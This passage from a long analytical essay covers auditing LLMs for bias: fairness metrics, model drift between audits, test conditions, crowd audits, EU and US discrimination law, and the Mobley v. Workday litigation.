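Some fairness measures make harm to small groups harder to detect. One multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so a 30-point disadvantage for 1% of applicants counts as only 0.3 points. Combining results across groups or jobs can also hide problems. For example, the pymetrics software's overall impact ratios passed, although the ratios for some positions failed.

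An auditor who uses invented applicants can avoid a shortage of cases by creating as many Roma women as the budget allows, but still has to decide which groups to include. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, five religions and three age bands make 180 combinations, and about nine of these would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Correcting for that many tests makes real gaps harder to detect.

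Even a large number of invented applicants may not reveal an employer's bias if all of them are too weak or too strong. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) points out that a given sample can fail to show that a job is discriminatory because the employer would have rejected the fictitious applicants whatever their race. The paper uses results from all the audited jobs to estimate the probability that a particular job is discriminatory. An auditor of one company's LLM could do something similar across vacancies, but would need results from many.

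For outcomes among real applicants, Ferrara and colleagues replace the fixed threshold with a test that adapts to each group's size. This prevents false alarms but can't make up for too little data. An auditor who finds no significant gap in a group of 20 should report that the group was too small to test, not that it passed.

### A model that changes after its audit

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how long an audit result lasts. Facchini repeated the same audit three times over 13 months, sending 248,400 requests to models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic. In each request, a model read a start-up pitch, decided whether to invest and named an amount. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied.

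The names suggested a woman or a man from one of six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. The universities were either famous (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) or less prestigious ones in the same three countries. This gave 216 founders, and each model assessed each founder 25 times.

The clearest bias favoured founders from famous universities. The table shows how much more money they received, in standard deviations of the amounts.

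| Model | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, same version throughout | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.0, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, then V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Large, 2024 and 2025 versions | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The bias had the same direction in all 16 runs. It also appeared in 33 of 36 combinations when six models assessed six start-ups, but its size and form varied greatly. In 2025, DeepSeek's model funded founders from famous universities seven percentage points more often than others and, among the founders it funded, gave them about €30,400 more. Its successor funded them 33 percentage points more often, but the difference in amounts shrank to €9,400. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would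 have reported a large improvement.

GPT-4.1 was the only model that Facchini could retest under the same name after a year. Its overall pattern of biases had changed significantly, even though the prompts were identical. For example, a sizeable advantage for French over White American names had disappeared. No single change remained significant once Facchini allowed for the small number of names and the number of comparisons, so the evidence supports only a change in the overall pattern. Over the following five weeks, the model changed much less on most measures.

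The other three models from 2025 were no longer available to test in the same way, because Google and Mistral had retired theirs and the platform that hosted DeepSeek's had withdrawn it. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-4.1 in January 2027. In October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it announced in its changelog.

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the providers' documents and contracts. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. The stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from no notice to six months. In the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months' notice instead of the promised six. New York City, by contrast, accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year.

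The study has clear limits as evidence about minority groups. A degree from a famous university is not a protected trait, and an investor might have a good reason to value it. Facchini chose this bias partly because it was large and appeared in all the models, so weaker biases might not persist in the same way. Each ethnic group had only six names, and the female names received more money in all 16 runs. Because Facchini repeated each model at most once, some of the changes could be ordinary variation between runs.

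The results also suggest that an old audit remains partly useful. Someone who read the 2025 findings would have known which bias to look for a year later, though not how large it would be. Facchini recommends auditing a provider's successive models as a series and repeating the audit whenever the provider announces that it will retire or redirect a model. Companies should also record which model answered each request and keep the exact prompts, so they can tell a change in the model from a change in their test.

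Repeating an audit takes relatively few requests (one of Facchini's runs took only 5,400), but an employer first has to notice that the model has changed, and providers can alter safety filters or infrastructure without changing the model's name. A regular check with 500 pairs of résumés would probably catch a five-point gap but usually miss a one-point gap. An organisation can avoid unannounced changes by running an open-weight model on its own computers, if it can afford the equipment and accept a possibly weaker model.

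### Test conditions and real use

Even an unchanged model may behave differently in use than it did in the audit. Three more case studies by Zollo and colleagues show that audit results can depend heavily on the auditor's choices.

One study examined red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers. The researchers had seven LLMs each write 1,000 hostile questions about women, then put the questions to four chatbots. Across all seven sets, Llama3-8B gave the most toxic answers, but on the questions written by Mistral-7B it appeared to be the safest of the four. A developer could therefore choose, perhaps without realising it, a test that makes a biased model look fair.

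Another study placed hostile questions about gay people after up to five ordinary exchanges about school mathematics or health. Gemma-2-9B seemed less biased than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when the questions came first, but it was consistently more biased when they came mid-conversation. Tests that start a new conversation every time also miss prejudice that can build up in an assistant's memory over many turns.

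The last one examined the guidance scale, a setting in Stable Diffusion 3 that users can change. At a value of 3, a classifier rated pictures of White, Black, Asian and Latina women as about equally sexualised. At values of 7 and above, the scores for Latina women were far higher, while the others stayed low.

Zollo and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate problems and used small models that are now old, so the cases don't show how often a standard test gives misleading results. They do support testing a model with the settings its users choose and the kinds of conversations they have. Vecchione and colleagues give an example from face recognition, in which the American Civil Liberties Union found that Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs. The testers had used the product's default confidence threshold of 80%, and Amazon objected that they should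 have used 99% for public safety uses.

A general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to test them all, so auditors have to set priorities. Mekky and colleagues weight their fairness scores by the seriousness of the possible harm. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health count three times, education, recommendations and translation twice, and news summaries and general chat once. The total is the weighted average, multiplied by 100:

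total = 100 × Σ(weight × score) / Σ(weight)

A plain average of the scores in the paper's table ranks the models in almost the same order as the weighted average, so the table doesn't support the paper's claim that the weights change the ranking considerably. Only two pairs of neighbouring models change places, o4-mini with GPT-4.1-mini and the smallest Llama model with the largest.

The weights are also open to dispute. Mekky and colleagues place education in the middle category because harm there is usually slower and easier to reverse. Someone worried about cumulative disadvantage could argue for a higher weight, because gaps in learning carry over. Any total can obscure a serious failure. GPT-4.1 scored 0.77 for film recommendations and 0.10 on one of the mental health tests, and a clinic needs to know the mental health score.

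### Following applicants across employers

An audit of one employer cannot identify people whom every employer rejects. Identifying them requires linking each person's applications across employers, as Bommasani and colleagues could do with the pymetrics records. When employers use LLMs, the employers, hiring-software vendors and model developers may each hold only some of the records.

Applicants could let researchers link their records, or a regulator could require vendors to provide them. Either approach would be expensive, and the records are sensitive because they show where people tried to find work and failed. The useful sample would be small, since few people in the pymetrics data applied to many positions. Researchers would also need a measure of ability, which the pymetrics study lacked.

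Sending the same invented applicants through several employers' systems would be cheaper. This can show whether the systems reject the same applicants, but researchers would have to guess which jobs real people would apply for.

### Letting the public look for bias

Professional auditors concentrate on hiring, credit and medicine, so they may miss small decisions that AI assistants make every day. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for bias in ordinary activities taken from a US survey of how people spend their time. GPT-5.4 played invented people of different races, gender identities and political views, 20 per group, and chose between two reasonable actions in each situation. It found 506 situations in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

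In 20 situations with a choice between a formal and an informal channel, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. The researchers suggest that an assistant with the same assumption about its user might phone a clinic instead of booking online, or text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate. The user would then have fewer records to support a later complaint or refund request. The harm would accumulate through trivial choices, but the experiment didn't test assistants working for real users.

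Alexander and colleagues then paid 500 people $3 each to compare pairs of these situations and choose which one deserved investigation more. The payments totaled $1,500, much less than an iterated audit costs. But when several participants judged the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. Across all 8,010 choices, 36 situations still had a clearly higher priority and 34 had a clearly lower one.

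Participants sometimes accept familiar stereotypes. In one scenario, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem scared, while another found it fitting. A crowd may therefore overlook stereotypes that most people share, so this kind of audit needs participants from the groups concerned.

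Volunteers can also supply records of what they receive. Vecchione and colleagues describe how the news organisation The Markup recruited a panel whose browsers recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. A similar panel for chatbots could reveal differences in everyday answers that no one thought to test for. The organisers would have to protect private conversations. Without random assignment, they also could not easily tell whether two people got different answers because of their group or because they asked different questions.

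### What a pass is worth

An audit can miss some kinds of harm, but that is not evidence that those harms exist. If someone dismisses every passed audit because the harm must be somewhere the audit didn't check, their claim of harm can't be tested. The letter experiment is evidence of systemic discrimination because the researchers measured a gap, not because ordinary audits would have missed it.

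A pass should also change people's minds about the things the audit did test. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a two-point racial gap and otherwise has none. An audit would detect the gap 80% of the time and would raise a false alarm 5% of the time. After a pass, the probability of a gap falls to 17%:

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.17

If an audit could not have detected a harm, it is equally likely to pass whether or not the harm exists. So if the probability of that harm was 50% before the audit, it is still 50% after a pass.

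Some audit results may also indicate biases that the audit did not test directly. Gao and colleagues found that models which favoured White names also tended to favour men's names, so a result for race is some evidence of how a model treats sex in the same task, though it is little evidence about the model's other uses.

Auditors can also make a pass more informative by reversing the burden of proof. In most audits, a model passes unless the data show a gap between groups, so a small sample makes a pass more likely. Singh and colleagues note that a company testing its own model might prefer to pass it only if the data show that any gap is smaller than a limit set in advance. Under that rule, the model fails if the audit has too few cases to show this.

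## Discrimination law and harm that no single output contains

An auditor can report a gap between groups without naming anyone it harmed, but in court someone usually has to show what they lost and who is responsible. The National Research Council remarked that legal standards treat discrimination as a single event. This also applies here, because a skew across a thousand pictures is not a single event in the way that a rejected application is.

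The table applies the main elements of a discrimination claim under EU law to two hypothetical cases. In the first, an image generator draws a man 95 times out of 100 when users ask for "a doctor". In the second, an employer has an LLM summarise job applications and uses another program to score the summaries. The LLM leaves out slightly more information when the applicant has a woman's name, so women get lower scores and fewer interviews.

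| Element | Doctor pictures | Summary and score |
|---|---|---|
| Covered area of life | Perhaps, as a service open to the public | Yes, recruitment |
| Disadvantaged person | Hard to identify | A rejected applicant |
| Comparator | Unclear | The same application under a man's name |
| Neutral practice | Arguably the generator as a whole | Scoring all summaries by one rule |
| Justification | "The pictures mirror society", probably not enough | Saving time, unless a fairer model would do |
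| Responsible party | The company offering the generator | The employer, and possibly the developer |

### Who is worse off

Outside work, the EU directives prohibit discrimination based only on ethnicity and sex, although some member states go further. Hacker and colleagues note that a model a law firm adapts for individually negotiated contracts could fall outside the rules, because the firm doesn't offer it to the general public. The rules apply more easily to a public image generator, but the directive on sex discrimination in goods and services excludes the content of media and advertising, so a court might first have to decide whether generated pictures are media content.

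The bigger obstacle to a claim over the doctor pictures is proving disadvantage. A woman who asks for a picture of a doctor gets the same pictures as a man, and nobody refuses her anything. A girl who gives up on medicine after years of such pictures has lost something, but she would have to prove that the pictures caused her decision. Hacker and colleagues expect this causal link to be too weak in most cases.

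Two German rulings show how much a finding of discrimination depends on what happens to a particular person. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice found that a bank did not disadvantage a female customer by using the masculine word for "customer" in its forms. In 2021, a Frankfurt court found that a railway company had directly discriminated against a non-binary customer. The company's website made customers choose between "Mr" and "Ms", so the customer had to deny their own identity to use it.

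Under EU law, a finding of discrimination does not always require a rejected applicant. In the *Feryn* case of 2008, a company director had said publicly that he would not recruit "immigrants", and the EU's Court of Justice treated this as direct discrimination even though no victim had come forward. Hacker and colleagues derive three conditions from this case and a later one about a radio interview: the statement must be public, relate to an actual recruitment policy, and have a decisive influence on hiring, at least in the eyes of the group concerned.

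A chatbot's remark that some group should not be hired will rarely meet the first two conditions unless an employer uses the chatbot to recruit. Hacker and colleagues argue that the remark could meet the third even in a private conversation, because the model will probably give other users the same output. The doctor pictures contain no statement about hiring.

Harassment is another possibility, because it doesn't require a lost job or service. The conduct has to violate a person's dignity and create a hostile, degrading or similar environment. Hacker and colleagues think a chatbot's statement that Muslims are the enemies of humanity could qualify. They want courts to presume that the chatbot has produced similar statements for other users unless the company proves otherwise. But in 2009, Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected a claim over xenophobic graffiti in a workplace toilet because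 the graffiti affected only a small part of the workplace. Hacker and colleagues reply that conversation, by contrast, is the core of what a chatbot offers.

Repetition therefore helps a claimant when each output is insulting. It helps much less with the doctor pictures, because a hundred inoffensive pictures don't easily amount to a hostile environment.

The applicant with the incomplete summary has a much clearer disadvantage. She also has a comparator, because EU law lets her compare her treatment with how the employer *would* have treated a man in the same position. Her difficulty is getting evidence, because she receives the rejection but not the summary, and only someone with access to the system can resubmit her application under a man's name.

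### One practice or two

The type of claim depends on which step she challenges. If she challenges the summary, her claim is direct discrimination, because the LLM changes the summary in response to her name. An employer can justify direct discrimination only if being a man is a genuine and determining requirement of the job. If she challenges the scoring, her claim is indirect discrimination, which is easier to justify, because the scoring program applies the same rule to every summary.

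If the LLM reacts to the wording of applications instead of names, both steps look neutral. She could then challenge the process as a whole under US law. Title VII normally requires a complainant to identify a particular practice, but she may treat the whole process as one practice if she can show that its parts can't be separated for analysis.

Hacker and colleagues suggest a similar approach to generators. They argue that a nightclub's decision to employ bouncers is neutral, even if some bouncers occasionally turn people away because of ethnicity. A company's decision to offer a generative model could count as a neutral practice in the same way. A court could then examine the model's overall effect, including patterns that can't be seen in any single output. A claim about the doctor pictures could rely on this neutral practice, but the claimant would still have to show a disadvantage that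 the law recognises.

If a woman had a discrimination claim over an image generator's output, the company behind it might answer that the pictures merely reflect a world in which men hold most prestigious jobs. Hacker and colleagues reject this defence because discrimination law exists partly to stop historical bias from being repeated. They would expect the developer to at least make reasonable efforts to diversify the output.

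In the hiring case, saving recruiters' time is a legitimate aim, but the employer also has to show that it needs this particular model. That would be hard if another model summarised applications equally well without the gap. Rickman's comparison of care summaries suggests such models can exist.

### Who has to pay

Under EU discrimination law, an employer is responsible for a discriminatory decision even if it didn't intend or notice the discrimination, so it can't avoid liability by blaming the model. The developer's liability is less certain. Hacker and colleagues propose making developers and the organisations using their models jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover full damages from either one.

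Suppose a court awards an applicant €10,000, and the developer is 60% at fault. She can collect the full amount from the employer, who can then recover €6,000 from the developer, unless their contract divides the cost differently. The applicant doesn't have to work out whether training data, post-training or the employer's instructions caused the bias, which she usually has no way of finding out.

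A German ruling on search engines suggests a more limited duty for developers. In 2013, the Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for autocomplete suggestions that violated someone's personality rights if it failed to take reasonable steps after learning of them. Hacker and colleagues see a parallel with LLMs. But a rule based on notice works best when someone can identify a specific harmful output. A company can block a defamatory phrase once a victim reports it, but blocking one picture would not fix a shortage of female doctors across a model's images.

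### What a provider can know

Joint liability gives developers a reason to reduce bias, but they may not know how customers use their models. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues examine what the law can reasonably require in this situation. They distinguish providers, which make a general-purpose model available to others, from deployers, which build it into a product or use it internally. In the hiring case, the LLM's developer is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

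Hacker and colleagues propose extending the AI Act's rules on training data to all general-purpose models and requiring providers to use up-to-date methods to reduce bias in their data. Raman and colleagues doubt that selecting better data can ensure fairness, because researchers don't know enough about how a provider's choices affect later uses. The gendered words in OLMo 3's training examples did not explain the rise in female characters, which supports their doubt.

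Raman and colleagues would instead have providers disclose who receives their models and help researchers study how development choices affect fairness. Deployers would share information about their users and any personalisation, and test for unfairness in the model, in the wider system and in society. For example, a speech recognition program may make more errors with speakers of African American English. If courts use the transcripts, the errors enter official records and can influence a judgment. Over many cases, these speakers may have less access to justice.

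Raman and colleagues oppose a fixed requirement for outputs, such as a minimum impact ratio of 80%, because a suitable standard depends on the use. Their approach suits chains of decisions because it requires someone to examine more than the model. But disclosure does not compensate people who are harmed, and they acknowledge that transparency may not prevent harm without a means of redress. Their proposal could work together with joint liability, because an applicant who sues under joint liability would need the kind of information that they want companies to collect.

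### Testing, random choice and a permitted range

Hacker and colleagues want to change the law to address harms like the doctor pictures. They draw on *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that racially separate schools were unequal even if their buildings, curricula and teachers' salaries were the same. Segregation gave Black children a feeling of inferiority that could affect their learning and later lives. They cite the case to show that courts can recognise an intangible injury, not to equate biased pictures with segregation, and they recommend that EU law recognise such injuries from biased generated content.

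*Brown* shows that the law can recognize such harm, but in that case the authorities assigned each child to a school because of race. An image generator doesn't assign its users to anything, so a new rule would have to specify who can sue over a pattern that millions of people have seen.

Hacker and colleagues also propose changes to the technology:

- **Mandatory testing.** All general-purpose models would need an assessment of biased output, with steps to reduce it. When Hacker and colleagues wrote in 2024, the AI Act required risk assessments only for the largest of these models and for high-risk uses.
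- **Randomised output.** A generator would vary the sex or ethnicity of the people it shows. With an even chance of a man or a woman, a user who requests ten doctors will get between two and eight women about 98% of the time.
- **A corridor of permissible output.** The provider would filter out toxic and discriminatory content and guarantee a basic level of inclusiveness. Deployers could then choose how far to go beyond that minimum. A publisher of children's books might want equal numbers of male and female doctors, while a market researcher might prefer the actual shares.

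Testing is the easiest of these to defend, because it doesn't dictate what a model produces. Randomisation needs exceptions for historical subjects, and someone has to choose the probabilities, which reopens the dispute over baselines. The corridor leaves more of the choice to deployers, but lawmakers still have to decide where it begins.

### Free expression and equal treatment

A legal duty to produce inclusive content would require companies to express things they might not choose to. It could also interfere with what users want to say, for example if a novelist asks for a hospital scene with only male doctors. For this reason, Hacker and colleagues reject specific inclusive content as a general legal requirement. People also disagree about what counts as inclusive. In March 2024, Bavaria banned gender-inclusive spellings, such as a noun with an asterisk inside it, in schools and public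 agencies, so a text that one authority considers inclusive could break another's rules.

The objection is stronger in the United States, where speech receives more legal protection than in Europe. It is weaker against a duty to test, and weaker still in the hiring case, because an employer that uses a summary to choose whom to interview is making a decision about an applicant rather than contributing to public debate. Hacker and colleagues accept some limits on the law's reach, because there are too many groups for every set of pictures to represent each one fully, and because the existing requirement of a tangible disadvantage or a hostile environment keeps courts from having to judge every stereotype.

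Another objection is that a correction that guarantees a certain result for each group must treat people differently by group. This matters little when an image generator draws fictional doctors, because no real man loses a job when it draws a woman. But if an employer adds points to women's scores to make up for poor summaries, some men will miss interviews because of their sex.

US law already restricts such corrections. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores on the basis of race, sex or other protected traits. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

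An employer can avoid this conflict by correcting the summary instead of the score. If the LLM never sees the applicant's name, as in a test by Zollo and colleagues, it can't leave more out of the summary because the name is a woman's, and no man is treated worse. The equal-treatment objection therefore applies to compensating a group for a biased process, but not to removing the bias.

### European rules at the end of 2026

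The EU's AI Act is mainly a product-safety law and applies alongside the discrimination directives. Its strictest duties depend on how an organisation uses a system. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so a provider of recruitment software will have to manage risks and check its training data for bias. An employer using the software will have to ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. These duties don't normally apply to general-purpose image generators. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the Act doesn't explicitly require them to prevent discrimination.

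The duties for recruitment systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the same date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which also include education and credit assessment.

The regulation also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Privacy rules can otherwise prevent the detection of indirect discrimination, because an auditor can't compare outcomes by ethnicity if nobody may record applicants' ethnicity.

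The rejected applicant doesn't have to wait until December 2027, because the discrimination directives already cover recruitment. She may also have a claim under data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that an agency's credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an applicant's score might count as the decision even if a recruiter formally sends the rejection. Hacker and colleagues think that treatment recommendations based on summaries of patient files could also qualify. They think most chatbot answers and pictures would not, because they aren't decisions about a person.

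### The federal retreat and local rules in the United States

US federal agencies have moved away from disparate impact, the doctrine best suited to challenging neutral practices. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump signed an order on 23 April 2025 telling the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the doctrine to enforce civil rights laws. The EEOC's guidance on assessing adverse impact from AI hiring tools is also gone from its website. The order cannot repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue, but they have to find their own lawyers and experts.

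States and cities have their own rules. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, describes a Connecticut law, SB 5, that took effect on 1 October 2026 and bars employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim. In the hiring case, a Connecticut employer could not escape liability by arguing that the LLM wrote the summary.

New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. It doesn't cover age bias, the main bias that the models in *Monocultural Biases* shared. A provider may also change its model before the next audit is due. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Mills reports that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

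### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is testing who is responsible when a vendor's software scores applicants and employers make the final decision. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. The case concerns screening tools in general, not generative models, but the vendor and employer divide the work as they do in the hiring chain.

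In July 2024, the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. The law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that a vendor can be liable under federal law as an employer's agent. The EEOC had supported Mobley on this question before the federal policy change.

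In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed people with similar age claims to join a collective action. It treated Workday's use of its recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as enough of a common policy at this stage, even though the applicants had sought different jobs at different companies, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out. This matters when harm accumulates across employers, because a single rejection may be too small or too hard to prove to justify a lawsuit.

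Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive. Judge Rita Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. A higher court could still reverse the ruling.

On 22 June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she held that a vendor acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own conduct, regardless of the employer's liability. She also accepted that the law can cover applicants in other states, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

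In the same order, Lin let one plaintiff argue that the tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, which would disadvantage disabled applicants without any mention of disability. She dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because it had been added without the court's permission. The order decides which claims can proceed, not whether Workday discriminated.

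Proving discrimination may be harder. Law360 reports that on 1 June 2026 a judge ruled that Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protects it. A legal duty to test would do little for claimants if companies could keep the results confidential. New York City's requirement to publish a summary of test results partly addresses this problem.

In November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify proposed classes based on race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer configures them, and that there is no evidence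 the features were used to assess most of the collective.

Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applications end in rejection or silence at any employer. The court would need to know how often this happened to each group, with and without the features. The plaintiffs' evidence also has a gap. Workday says their expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.
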